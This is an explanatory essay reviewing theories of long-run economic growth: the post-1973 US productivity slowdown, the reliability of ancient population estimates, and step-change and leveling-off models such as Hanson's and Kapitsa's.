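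With φ at −2.1, a reasonable land share of about 0.15 gives this result. The same diminishing returns that economists measure in the 20th century could have applied for seven thousand years, without research suddenly becoming harder.

With a land share of 0.3, the same φ gives a power of only 0.07, and population growth would have risen by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 17. To match the data, φ must have been around −0.5 in the past and dropped later. In that case, both explanations are partly right, and steepening diminishing returns caused some of the slowdown usually attributed to falling births.

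This check relies on two points from a very uncertain series, and the growth rate for 5000 BCE could easily be off several-fold. It also assumes that the same equation applies to people in farming villages and researchers in laboratories. But it shows that a constant φ is possible, which reduces the need for the rival explanation.

### Davidson's case for demography

Davidson concludes that the demographic transition ended the acceleration, because "with realistic parameter values" capital and technology alone couldn't keep growth accelerating. The calculations above support his conclusion if φ is near −2.1 and the land share is modest.

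Calling the fall in births decisive still needs some care, because the 20th century's research boom could have sped up growth even after births fell. US research effort grew by 4.3% a year for decades after the fall, much faster than the population. If λ/(1−φ) were 2, as Kremer estimated, this would have pushed TFP growth towards 8.6% a year, with most of the adjustment happening within a few decades. With a ratio of 0.32, the same growth in research effort supports TFP growth of only about 1.4% a year, close to the actual rate.

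Kremer's ratio is much higher because he compared productivity growth with population growth, which leaves out the rising share of people who work in research. This omission may be reasonable for early farming societies, but it makes his estimate a poor guide to the modern period.

The most convincing explanation needs both demography and diminishing returns. Births stopped rising with output, which broke the feedback loop, and diminishing returns were strong enough to offset the extra research that rich countries later funded. Demography is the more likely explanation for the timing, because there is good evidence that family size changed in the late 19th century and no direct evidence that φ did. This explanation of the timing doesn't require falling births to have been sufficient on their own, but it would fail if research returns turned out to have dropped sharply around 1900.

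### Why growth stayed near 2%

If income growth is about a third of population growth in the long run, population growth of 1% a year sustains income growth of only about 0.3% a year, well below the 2% that the United States has kept up.

In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones accounts for the difference by dividing US growth since the 1950s into its sources.

| Source of growth in US income per person | Percentage points a year |
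|---|---|
| More schooling and skill per person | 0.5 |
| A larger share of the population in work | 0.2 |
| Better use of talent | 0.3 |
| A rising share of people doing research | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 |

The largest item is the rising share of people doing research. Jones counts better use of talent separately because it raises output even without new ideas.

The two research items depend on the assumption that 1% more research effort eventually raises productivity by about a third of 1%. That figure comes from the same evidence as Bloom and colleagues' estimate, so the table doesn't independently support a φ near −2.1. If growth slowed for reasons outside research, as Fort and colleagues suggest, research contributed more to growth than Jones allows and something else reduced growth.

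It is a little suspicious that such different sources added up to nearly the same total for so long. This may be partly because productivity responds slowly to research, which smooths out changes in effort, and it could also be partly luck. Because so few theories explain steady growth convincingly, Davidson is more inclined to see the past century as a transition from faster-than-exponential to slower-than-exponential growth.

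On Jones's figures, 1.7 of the 2 percentage points come from changes that can't continue forever, and only 0.3 from population growth.

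## Why productivity growth fell again after 1973

US income per person has grown at a steady 2% a year, but productivity growth has varied widely. Output per hour grew quickly for a generation after the Second World War, slowed sharply around 1973, recovered between about 1995 and 2004, and then slowed again. Economists have proposed many causes for these slowdowns, but the same causes may not explain why world growth left its hyperbolic trend, because growth in frontier income had stopped accelerating about seventy years before 1973.

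### The productivity record

*The Past, Present and Future of European Productivity* (Bergeaud 2024) breaks down growth since 1890 by source. In the table, growth in output per hour is the sum of Bergeaud's figures for TFP and capital per hour of work, and growth in income per person is GDP growth minus population growth. All figures are percentages per year.

| Period | US TFP | US output per hour | US income per person | Euro-area TFP | Euro-area output per hour |
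|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1890–1913 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 1913–50 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 1950–75 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 1975–95 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 1995–2005 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 2005–22 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

US income per person grew almost as fast after 1975 as before, although growth in output per hour had roughly halved, mainly because a larger share of Americans had jobs. The employed share of the population had barely changed since 1913, but it rose by 0.7% a year from 1975 to 1995 as more women and the large post-war generation took jobs. Between 1913 and 1950, by contrast, output per hour grew by 3% a year while hours per worker fell by 1% a year, so people took about a third of the gain as free time.

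Growth in income per person at the frontier hasn't sped up since 1900. Growth in total factor productivity did for a time, rising from 1.0% to 2.5% a year, but it then fell back, whereas on a hyperbolic trend it would have kept rising.

TFP growth fell by 2 percentage points in the euro area after 1975, compared with 0.7 in the United States. Europe's fall was larger because it had spent the previous 25 years catching up. Much of the fall in world growth in the 1970s probably came from countries that had been catching up and had less technology left to copy.

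Europe also missed the revival of 1995 to 2004, which came from making and using computers. *Transatlantic Technologies* (Gordon and Sayed, 2020) found that productivity growth in ten Western European countries slowed from 2.31% to 1.26% a year while American growth recovered. Productivity growth then slowed in both regions after 2005. Jacquet (2024), using data from the Conference Board, a business research group, estimates that trend TFP growth in the euro area has been below zero since the early 2000s. Bergeaud's figures are slightly positive but also show a long decline.

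US output per hour in businesses outside farming has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019, according to official estimates reported in the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The 3.6% in the headline is one quarter's growth at an annual rate, and growth from a year earlier was 2.1%. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) gives revised figures of 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025. *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson, 2016) puts growth at 2.7% from 1947 to 1973, 1.5% from 1974 to 1994, and 2.8% from 1995 to 2004. Recent growth is about halfway between the slow and fast periods. The period since 2019 also includes the pandemic, so it is early to call it a second revival.

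### Inventions that could happen only once

The economist Robert Gordon thinks the fast growth before 1973 was the exception. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he traces it to inventions of the late 19th century, above all electricity and the internal combustion engine. Factories had run their machines from a central steam engine through shafts and belts. Electric motors gave each machine its own power source, which was safer and let managers rearrange the factory floor. Once every factory had made this change, more motors added little. Similarly, the interstate highways made truck drivers far more productive after the 1950s, but the country could build the network only once.

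Gordon regards the faster productivity growth of 1995 to 2004 as a brief exception to the post-1973 slowdown. Solow had remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Their effect appeared there about a decade later. Gordon and Sayed take the slowdown after 2005 as evidence that computers and the internet gave a temporary boost instead of starting a new era of fast growth.

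The main objection to Gordon's theory is that a major technology can raise productivity more than once. Syverson points out that the gains from electricity and the combustion engine came in several waves, so computers might also bring another. Growth since 2019 makes this more believable. Gordon's theory is also better at describing past slowdowns than at predicting the next one, because it is hard to judge an invention's importance except by the growth that followed it.

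In *The Great Stagnation* (2011), Tyler Cowen made the related argument that Americans had used up several easy sources of growth, including free land and the education of the many able children who had previously left school early. Free land ran out much too early to explain a break in 1973, but schooling is a more promising explanation, and economists can measure its contribution.

### An older workforce and slower gains in schooling

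The economist Dietrich Vollrath argues in *Fully Grown* (2020) that slow growth is mostly a result of success. He studies a later and slightly different change, the fall in growth of US income per person from 2.25% a year between 1950 and 2000 to 1.00% between 2000 and 2016. His preferred breakdown of this 1.25-percentage-point drop, as given in Clancy's *Maybe There is No Technological Slowdown*, attributes 0.80 points to slower growth in human capital, 0.20 to the shift in spending from goods to services, 0.15 to less movement of workers and firms, and 0.10 to people moving house less. None of these causes requires technology to have improved more slowly.

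Human capital here includes the number of workers and their hours, as well as their skills. Z/Yen's *Fully Grown* (2021), a set of slides on the book, gives each part's contribution in percentage points a year.

| Part of human capital | 1950–2000 | 2000–16 |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Experience | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Workers as a share of the population | 0.45 | −0.35 |
| Weekly hours | −0.25 | −0.19 |
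| Total | 0.96 | −0.15 |

Most of the change came from shifts in the share of people in work. When birth rates fell in the 1960s, the country had many young adults starting work and fewer children to support. The new workers were also better educated than their parents. In LSE's *Slow economic growth is a sign of success* (2020), Vollrath estimates that this wave of workers made growth in 1990 about 1.25 percentage points faster than just after the Second World War. Growth slowed when the same generation began to retire.

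Retirement doesn't account for all of the fall in employment. The reviewer for Inside Story, an Australian magazine, objects that the share of Americans aged 15 to 64 in the workforce fell by more than four percentage points between 2000 and 2020, which is hard to describe as success. Without that fall, the workforce would have been about 5% bigger. The Manhattan Institute's *‘Fully Grown’ Review* adds that Vollrath doesn't really explain why productivity grows so slowly within many industries.

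Vollrath's explanation also doesn't account for the slowdown of 1973, because the post-war generation was joining the workforce then. Their arrival helps explain why incomes kept rising after productivity slowed. Their inexperience may have lowered output per hour at first, but the women who entered factories during the Second World War were also inexperienced, and they performed well.

### The growing weight of slow sectors

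Performing a string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes as it did two centuries ago, but the players earn far more. The economist William Baumol used examples like this to show how progress in one industry raises costs in another. When factories become more productive, wages rise there, and orchestras and hospitals have to match them to keep their staff, so their prices rise relative to those of factory goods. If people keep buying about the same mix of goods and services, they spend a larger share of their income on the sectors where productivity grows slowly.

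Total productivity growth is roughly the average of each sector's growth, weighted by its share of spending. If productivity grows by 3% a year in industry and 1% in services, and people divide their spending equally between them, total productivity grows by 2%. If the share of services rises to three quarters, total productivity grows by only 1.5%, even though neither sector has slowed down.

To measure the effect, Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2012) calculated how fast US productivity would have grown if the mix of sectors had never changed. After adjusting hours for workers' skills, they found that it would have grown 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points a year faster between 1947 and 2010. Vollrath's estimate for the period after 2000 is similar, at 0.20 points. However, productivity has grown faster in services such as finance than in those that people don't buy on an ordinary market,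 where it barely changed over the last thirty years of the data.

The drag from Baumol's effect is real but too small to explain most of the slowdown. Annual growth in output per hour was 1.1 percentage points lower after 1975 than in the quarter-century before. The mix of spending also changes gradually, so the effect can't easily explain a sudden break in 1973, and it would have worked against the recovery in 1995.

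### Expensive energy and stricter rules

The 1973 break coincided with an oil shock. Arab producers cut supplies that October, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. Many machines and vehicles that had been profitable with cheap fuel became unprofitable, and firms had to spend money to save energy when they might otherwise have spent it to produce more. Cheap oil had helped electricity and engines spread. Bergeaud cites estimates that annual oil consumption per person rose from 4.7 barrels in 1920 to 15.7 in 1950, or about 4% a year.

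The oil shock probably made the 1970s worse without causing two decades of slow growth. Energy is a fairly small part of most firms' costs. If it makes up 5% of an economy's costs and firms use a fifth less of it, the result is a one-time fall in output of only about 1%. Oil prices also collapsed in 1986, but American productivity growth didn't recover until about 1995.

J. Storrs Hall, an engineer and writer, makes a broader argument in *Where Is My Flying Car?* American energy use per person had long been rising, but it levelled off in the 1970s, and he blames much of this on regulation and hostility to nuclear power. He argues that energy's share of costs doesn't capture the harm, because the machines that would have needed far more energy were never built. This could be true, but nobody can measure what those machines would have produced. Energy use might also have levelled off because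 growth had slowed or because engines and appliances became more efficient.

Regulation could also have slowed growth by making building projects slower and more expensive. The US Environmental Protection Agency opened in 1970, and safety and land-use rules multiplied over the next decade. Many of the benefits of these rules, such as cleaner air, aren't counted in GDP. The most suggestive evidence is from construction, which accounts for roughly one percentage point of the fall in trend US GDP growth between 1950 and 1980, partly because other industries depend on new buildings. But that figure includes every cause of slower growth in construction, so the effect of regulation must be smaller.

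Regulation also fits the timing of the slowdown poorly. Congress deregulated airlines, trucking and railways between 1978 and 1980, but productivity growth stayed low for another fifteen years. Growth also slowed across Western Europe, where countries had different rules and introduced them at different times. Regulation may still explain why some industries did especially badly.

### Whether the statistics missed the growth

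Productivity growth may have slowed less than the official figures show. Statisticians have to decide how much of a price rise reflects better quality, and they assign no value to the use of a free online map. But mismeasurement can create an apparent slowdown only if the error grows over time. If statisticians miss half a percentage point of growth every year, they understate growth equally before and after the slowdown, so they still measure its size correctly.

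Syverson calculated how large the new error would have to be to explain the slowdown after 2004. Growth in output per hour fell by 0.381 percentage points per quarter, and over 43 quarters this adds up:

1.00381^43 ≈ 1.178

Without the slowdown, businesses outside farming would have produced almost 18% more by late 2015. Using a measure of productivity for the whole economy, which slowed a bit less, Syverson estimated the missing output at $2.7 trillion a year, or $8,400 for every American. He then tested whether new technology could have produced that much value without it showing up in the statistics.

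He first compared about thirty rich countries. If the statistics had missed the benefits of digital technology, countries that make or use more of it should have had larger slowdowns. He found no such relationship. He then collected estimates of what the internet is worth to people beyond what they pay for it. The largest, based on a generous value for the time people spend online, was about a third of the missing output, and most were less than a tenth.

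Syverson also looked at the industries that make digital products and provide related services. Their productivity would have had to rise by 363% in 11 years to account for all of the missing output. He then compared national income with national output, which should be equal. Measured income had exceeded measured output by an average of 0.4% of GDP since 2004. This could mean firms were paying workers to make things they gave away, but the gap opened in 1998, when productivity was still growing fast, and it came from high profits rather than wages.

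Syverson doesn't consider any single test decisive, but together they make it very unlikely that mismeasurement explains most of the slowdown after 2004. The tests can't establish whether it explains the 1973 slowdown, and he notes that researchers had suggested several plausible sources of measurement error for an earlier slowdown too. It would be odd, though, if statisticians had become worse at measuring output in 1973, better in 1995 and worse again in 2004.

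Economists also dispute whether Europe's lag behind the United States reflects a true decline in relative productivity. Paul Krugman has argued that it doesn't. Aghion, Bergeaud and Garicano, in *The Mismeasurement of Europe's Productivity*, reply that he compares the two economies using each year's prices, which doesn't show how fast either one's productivity has grown. If a country makes twice as many chips and their price halves, their value at each year's prices is unchanged, even though the country's workers have become more productive.

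### Growth by constant additions

In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) offers a different reason to doubt the slowdown. He accepts the data but thinks economists have compared them with the wrong trend. Most models assume that TFP grows by a constant percentage each year, but he finds that it grows by a constant amount. If US TFP in 1947 is set at 1, it has risen by about 0.0245 a year since then.

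If TFP rises by the same amount each year, its percentage growth rate falls. In 1947, an addition of 0.0245 meant growth of 2.45%. After about forty years TFP had doubled, so the same addition meant growth of only about 1.2%. The table compares this rule with Bergeaud's figures.

| Period | US TFP growth by the rule | Actual US TFP growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–75 | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| 1975–95 | 1.3% | 1.0% |
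| 1995–2005 | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| 2005–22 | 0.9% | 0.6% |

The rule accounts for most of the fall after 1975 without assuming any change in the economy, but it doesn't explain why growth revived after 1995 or fell so low after 2005. Philippon suggests that the dip in the late 1970s might reflect the fading effects of electricity and that the later recovery might reflect the arrival of computers, which is close to Gordon's view.

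To test the idea, Philippon fitted two trends to US data from 1947 to 1983, one growing by a steady percentage (exponential) and the other by a steady amount (additive), and used them to forecast TFP up to 2019. Both fit the early years equally well, but the exponential forecast was much too high, while the additive one came close. He then made ten-year forecasts for 23 countries from 1890 onwards. The additive forecasts were more accurate for every country, and the errors of the exponential forecasts were typically 30% to 60% larger.

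Measured this way, productivity growth slowed in the euro area and Japan but not in the United States. The average yearly addition to TFP, as a share of the American level in 1947, fell from 0.037 before 1991 to 0.016 afterwards in the euro area, and from 0.029 to 0.012 in Japan. It stayed at 0.026 in Denmark and rose from 0.022 to 0.028 in Sweden. The end of catch-up growth can explain why the euro-area and Japanese additions shrank towards the American figure of about 0.027, but not why they fell so far below it.

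When TFP rises by a constant amount each year, income per person rises by an increasing amount, because better technology makes it worthwhile to invest in more capital, which raises output further. The percentage growth rate of income per person still gradually approaches zero.

The yearly addition to TFP has changed size a few times. With US TFP in 1890 set at 1, Philippon finds yearly additions of 0.017 until about 1933 and 0.057 since. This increase came decades after the invention of electric power, a delay Gordon explains by follow-on inventions and the greater power available to each worker. Using British income per person as a rough guide to TFP before 1914, Philippon finds earlier breaks between 1650 and 1700 and around 1830. He also considers what would have happened if the boom of the 1930s had come twenty years earlier. With exponential growth, US output per hour today would be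 about twice as high, which he finds implausible. With additive growth, GDP would be about 15% higher.

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, test the claim more formally. (This is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not the growth theorist Charles Jones.) They start with a strong presumption in favour of exponential growth in 1890 and update it as each forecast succeeds or fails. The evidence is inconclusive until about 1960, but by 2022 it almost entirely favours the additive model. They acknowledge that they can't reject growth that curves upwards more gently than an exponential. A later version of the paper more cautiously describes US growth as "conditionally additive".

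A commenter in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear*, an online forum thread, reports a critique in which exponential curves fit better over longer periods. According to the critique, the additive model does well on recent data mainly because of how it treats random errors. Philippon's result is also limited because his model allows breaks in the trend, and with enough breaks, a chain of straight lines can follow almost any curve.

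Recent growth is mild evidence against the additive model too. The model implies that TFP should now be growing by about 0.8% a year. With Philippon's figure of 30% for capital's share, output per hour should then grow by 0.8/0.7, or about 1.1% a year. It has actually grown by 2.2% a year since 2019, though that is only seven years.

Constant additions also don't solve the puzzle about research, as Philippon admits. Jones and colleagues say their results imply a φ close to zero, meaning existing technology neither helps nor hinders further additions. But Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s. If the yearly addition hasn't changed, each researcher now adds about a 23rd as much as in the 1930s, even in absolute terms. So either extra researchers contribute almost nothing, or φ is well below zero.

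### The missing acceleration before 1970

Most explanations of the fall after 1973 make it harder to understand why income growth at the frontier did not speed up between 1900 and 1970. During those years, energy was getting cheaper and more plentiful, schooling was rising quickly, electricity was transforming factories, and there were few environmental rules. If Gordon, Cowen, Vollrath and Hall are right about how much these conditions helped, growth should have sped up while they lasted. It stayed near 2%, so growth from other sources must have been weaker than it looked.

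Baumol's effect does slow growth, because faster progress in some industries shifts spending towards industries where progress is slower. In theory this could hold back acceleration indefinitely, and it would matter again if machines could do most tasks but not all. But a hyperbolic trend would have raised the growth rate several times over between 1900 and 1970, and a drag of 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points a year is too small to explain the shortfall. For part of the period, workers were also leaving farms for more productive factory jobs, which raised growth.

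If statisticians undervalued early electric light, cars and medicines, mismeasurement could hide some acceleration. Correcting the error would raise measured growth in the first half of the century but also make the later slowdown larger. Growth would still have stopped accelerating, but a few decades later.

Philippon's additive pattern fits both periods best, since it allows no acceleration between breaks and predicts falling percentage growth after each one. However, it doesn't explain why this happened. Diminishing returns to research and the fall in births can together account for the missing acceleration and a gradual decline afterwards, while the more particular causes help explain why growth fell in the 1970s and recovered in the 1990s. Reversing those particular causes might bring US productivity growth back to the 2.7% a year of 1947 to 1973, when growth was fast but not accelerating.

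## One curve, a few step changes, or the start of levelling off

Most of the explanations so far assume that growth followed a hyperbolic trend and then left it. Some researchers doubt that growth was ever hyperbolic. They think it stepped up once or twice and was otherwise fairly steady, in which case no hyperbolic trend ended around 1900. Others accept the curve but think it was bound to level off. It is hard to choose between these views because nobody knows how many people were alive before 1500.

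### Where the ancient figures come from

The most widely used population estimates come from an atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. Ancient China and Rome left some census figures, but most of the atlas's early numbers are educated guesses. Newberry notes in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* that McEvedy and Jones based their estimate of world population before 10,000 BCE partly on the population density of modern gorillas.

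Other estimates provide little independent check, because they mostly borrow from one another. Kremer, Maddison and HYDE (a database of past population and land use) all use figures from McEvedy and Jones, who relied heavily on work from decades earlier. The demographer J. N. Biraben wrote that he collected published figures for each country, then "drew a curve through these figures and extended it into the past". The economist Colin Clark often assumed a growth rate where he had no data. Both methods can make growth look smooth where records are missing.

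In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

Estimates of world output before 1500 add very little to the population estimates. Maddison assumed that income per person stayed close to subsistence, so his early output figures are roughly population multiplied by a constant. DeLong estimated earlier incomes from the relationship between income and population growth after 1820. With either method, an error in population becomes an error in output, so the output series can't confirm the population series.

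HYDE's compilers put the possible error in world population at 10% for 1800, 25% for 1700, 50% for the year 850 and 75% for the year 1. They also give a second range twice as wide. The table shows what these ranges mean for acceleration, assuming populations of 4 million in 10,000 BCE and 425 million in 1500.

| Population in the year 1 | Yearly growth, 10,000 BCE to year 1 | Yearly growth, year 1 to 1500 |
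|---|---|---|
| 43 million (75% lower) | 0.024% | 0.15% |
| 170 million (Kremer's figure) | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 231 million | 0.041% | 0.041% |
| 298 million (75% higher) | 0.043% | 0.024% |

If the true figure for the year 1 was about a third higher than Kremer's, growth didn't accelerate between the two periods. If the figure was even higher, growth slowed down.

These errors matter much less for forecasts. Davidson reports that when Roodman moved every data point to the top or the bottom of its range, the median date of explosive growth changed by less than five years. Ancient growth was far slower than today's on any of these figures, and that is enough for a fitted hyperbola to predict explosive growth. But the same test can't show whether growth rose gradually for ten thousand years or jumped near the end.

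Physical evidence might eventually settle this. Archaeologists can estimate past populations by counting radiocarbon-dated remains, assuming that more people leave more behind. But some kinds of remains disappear over time, and what people leave also changes with how they live. Geneticists can estimate past populations from mutations in living people. Their usual measure, effective population size, depends on how much genetic variety survives, so it can fall while the number of people rises, for example when one group wipes out another.

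Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, is far more confident in the data. He plotted 1 divided by population, which falls in a straight line when growth is hyperbolic with B equal to 1. He found straight stretches from 10,000 to 500 BCE, from 500 to 1200 CE and from 1400 to 1950, and concluded that there had never been an industrial take-off in population.

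This supports a single curve less strongly than it seems to, because Nielsen needed a new line each time, and the constant that sets the pace fell by a factor of 6.5 between the first stretch and the later ones. He also calls the data since the year 1 exceptionally good, partly because independent estimates from 400 to 1850 agree to within 10%. But Newberry found that the estimators copied one another, in which case their estimates would agree even if they were all wrong.

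### One slow step between 1500 and 1900

Garfinkel argues that the growth rate may have risen only once since the spread of farming, in a slow step between about 1500 and 1900. Before that, growth was low and irregular, perhaps with a limit that no society could exceed for long. Afterwards, it settled at a much higher rate. On this view, the steady 2% growth of income per person at the frontier is normal for an industrial economy.

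He fitted the hyperbolic equation to population data up to 1700 and got a confidence interval for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, as he reports in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* Since zero means exponential growth, the data are consistent with either no acceleration or mild acceleration. Davidson's estimate of 0.18 for output up to 1600 falls near the middle of the range.

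Roodman objected that Garfinkel's paper mostly tests Kremer's claim that B is 1, even though any value above zero still leads to infinity. Garfinkel accepted this. Showing that Kremer's particular curve fits badly is easier than showing that growth didn't speed up.

Garfinkel's other reasons come from economic history. The industrial revolution began in Britain, while China, which was similarly advanced and had about 30 times as many people, made little technical progress in the same period. If a larger population were the main cause of faster invention, one would expect China to have industrialized first. Growth before 1700 also seems to have had different sources from later growth. China's growth between 200 and 1800 came largely from new crops, reclaimed land and wider markets. People got nearly all their energy from plants, which they ate, fed to animals or burned, and this restricted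 how much they could make or move until coal removed the limit in the 19th century.

Roodman replied that economists usually define technology as anything that raises output from the same inputs, which includes institutions and culture. A larger population may include more societies that try different arrangements and copy what works. This is a fair defence, but it makes the model harder to test, since almost any cause of growth then counts as technology.

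Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took part in the discussion, raised a more serious objection: if growth depended on energy, schooling, trade, law and attitudes to progress, there is no obvious reason for all of them to change at once, and separate causes would make growth rise gradually. Garfinkel answers that one change may have led to the next. In the economic historian Robert Allen's account, for example, trade raised English wages, which gave people a reason to invent labour-saving machines. Cheap coal made the machines worth running, so growth that began with trade could continue through invention.

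Christiano also argued that growth rose continuously after 1500, the only period with decent data. That fits a smooth curve better than a sudden jump. But a slow step would also look continuous in world totals, because countries industrialised at different times. Much of the early rise in population also probably came from a one-time event, the arrival of American potatoes and maize in the Old World.

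A slow step change fits the dates of the slowdown quite well. Frontier countries finished the change by about 1900, while world growth kept rising until the 1960s because other countries were still going through it. But the theory doesn't explain why the new rate should be steady. Frontier countries greatly increased their research effort in the 20th century, yet their growth stayed near 2%, and explaining that still requires diminishing returns or something similar.

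### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made the step view mathematical in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). He treats the world economy as a combination of parts that each grow at a constant rate. A fast-growing part that starts out tiny has no visible effect for a long time. Overall growth speeds up as that part becomes a larger share of the total, and is steady again once it dominates.

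Hanson used DeLong's output series and extended it to two million BCE with population estimates based on genetics. In the version of May 2000, he first added four exponentials together. He then tried three exponentials with an adjustable speed of transition:

total = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

where x is the old part of the economy and y is the new one. If a is 1, this is ordinary addition. A larger a makes the change more sudden, and an a close to zero makes it very slow.

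| Mode of growth | Doubling time, four added together | Date it became the largest | Doubling time, adjustable version | Date it became the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

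The fitted value of a is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson suggests that farming replaced hunting quickly because the two competed for land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factories made better farm tools.

Both versions of Hanson's model fit closely, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in 2004. But each version has eight constants, while a simple hyperbola has only two or three, and extra constants nearly always improve a fit. Christiano adds that a model with more constants should start with a lower probability, because each exact combination of values is less likely to be right.

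Hanson checked his models by refitting them to data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The adjustable version, which Hanson prefers, predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the change to industry 40 years too late.

The years since 2000 are a harder test, and his preferred version has done badly on it. Its old and new parts are equal in size in 2020, so its growth rate that year is the average of theirs. The old part doubles every 909 years, which is growth of 0.08% a year, and the new part doubles every 6.3 years, which is 11%, so the average is about 5.5%. World output grew by 3.6% a year in the 2010s. In the four-part version, growth levels off at just under 5%, which is also too high.

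The slowdown still needs explaining even in a model built from steady growth rates. Such a model can treat steady income growth at the frontier as normal, but the fall in world growth since the 1960s is still a surprise.

Under Hanson's model, growth could also speed up again. Each new mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before, and if that happened again, world output would double about every two weeks. He thought such a change was likely within a century. Two or three past jumps are far too few to support a forecast like this, but the forecast shows that someone who sees past growth as a series of steps can still expect much faster growth. Garfinkel likewise thinks that two past jumps would, on their own, suggest better-than-even odds of at least one more.

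### From land to factories

Hanson's equations describe steps without explaining them, but Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott offered an explanation in a model they called "Malthus to Solow". As Davidson summarises it, the economy at first depends on land, so each extra worker adds less output than the last. Technology improves for reasons outside the model, and eventually firms find it profitable to switch to a method that uses much less land.

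Suppose a farm worker produces 100 units a year, just enough to live on. Better farming doesn't raise output per worker for long, because the population grows until each worker is back at 100. An industrial method is known but unused, because it would yield only 2 units per worker. If it improves by 2% a year, it reaches 100 after about 200 years, and firms begin to adopt it. From then on, extra people no longer lower income by crowding the land, and income per person grows by 2% a year.

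In this example, income stays flat for centuries and then grows steadily, although technological progress never speeds up. The example doesn't require a feedback loop from people to ideas, and growth stops accelerating when the switch ends.

The industrial method has to improve by 2% a year for the 200 years before the switch, while nobody uses it. Another 300 years earlier, it would have to be nearly 400 times less productive still. It is hard to believe that people made such rapid progress on methods with no practical use, although they do improve tools in workshops before factories adopt them. Hanson's sum of exponentials has the same problem. An industrial economy that doubles every 15 years and was the largest part of the world economy in 1903 would have been worth far less than a cent in the year 1.

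Something must therefore have sped up invention, and one candidate is the loop between people and ideas. Jones's model and Galor and Weil's model both combine this loop with a change around the industrial revolution, so the curve and step explanations aren't mutually exclusive.

### Fitting a curve to a step

Roodman's simulations support the step view in one respect, because output grew faster in the 19th century than his model predicted. In the discussion with Garfinkel, he wrote that accelerations "may be best seen as episodic" and that he gives significant weight to the possibility that they are over. He would still like a theory in which the state of the economy determines when the next step comes, and a sum of exponentials doesn't provide one.

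When Davidson refitted that model to shortened data, all seven versions, even the one starting in 1800, predicted that growth would eventually become explosive. The predicted dates were later when he left out more of the early data. These results might seem to favour the smooth curve.

A series containing a single step would give similar results. Suppose growth was 0.1% a year until 1500, rose to 3% by 1900 and then stayed there. The economy would be larger and growing faster at the end than at the start, so fitting a model that ties growth to size would give a positive B and predict an explosion. Leaving out the early centuries would give more weight to the steady modern period and delay the predicted date. Davidson says his own model will predict explosive growth whenever growth rises on average over the series.

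The refits therefore show that the forecast doesn't depend on guesses about ancient times, but they can't be used to distinguish a smooth curve from a step. The best evidence would be reliable growth rates from before 1500, which nobody has. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, calls accelerating growth a reasonable though ambiguous fit to the record. That seems a little generous for the period before 1500 but about right overall. On any of these views, population did stop following a hyperbola, but frontier income may never have had a long trend to break.

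### Curves that level off

A third group of models keeps the hyperbola but bends it before it reaches infinity. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitsa did this for population in the 1990s by adding one term:

people added per year = C / [(t₁ − t)² + τ²]

Adding τ makes the yearly increase peak at the date t₁ and then decline, instead of becoming infinite at that date as in von Foerster's curve. The population then approaches a ceiling of πC/τ. Kapitsa put C at about 186 billion, t₁ at 2007 and τ at 42 years, which gives a ceiling of about 14 billion people. He interpreted τ as a human timescale, reasoning that a population can't transform itself much faster than people live and have children. Hanson says such corrections mostly assume that population is near fundamental limits, but Kapitsa didn't blame a shortage of resources.

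Kapitsa's formula gives about 5.2 billion people for 1990, which is close to the true figure. It is less accurate on growth rates, putting the peak at about 1.7% around 1990, when actual growth had peaked at 2.1% in the 1960s. The United Nations now expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion and then decline slowly, so births have fallen sooner and further than his formula implies.

In a model by Andrey Korotayev and his colleagues, population grows faster when people have more output above subsistence, but more slowly as literacy spreads, and literacy spreads faster in richer societies. Population therefore follows a hyperbola while few people can read and levels off when nearly everyone can. Output above subsistence per person grows at a rate proportional to population, so its growth becomes exponential once population levels off.

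This model accounts for the earlier acceleration and a steady growth rate at the end. But it also implies that growth should have risen with population throughout the 20th century. World population tripled between 1950 and 2019, while output per person grew no faster in the 2010s than in the 1950s. Like Romer's model, it leaves out the fact that ideas got harder to find.

Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette expected a change of regime rather than a smooth ceiling. They modelled growth as a hyperbola with oscillations that speed up as a critical date approaches, and they put that date at around 2050. A few slow decades could be one of the oscillations, with the change of regime still to come. Their model barely specifies the new regime, so most outcomes after 2050 could count as a success for the model.

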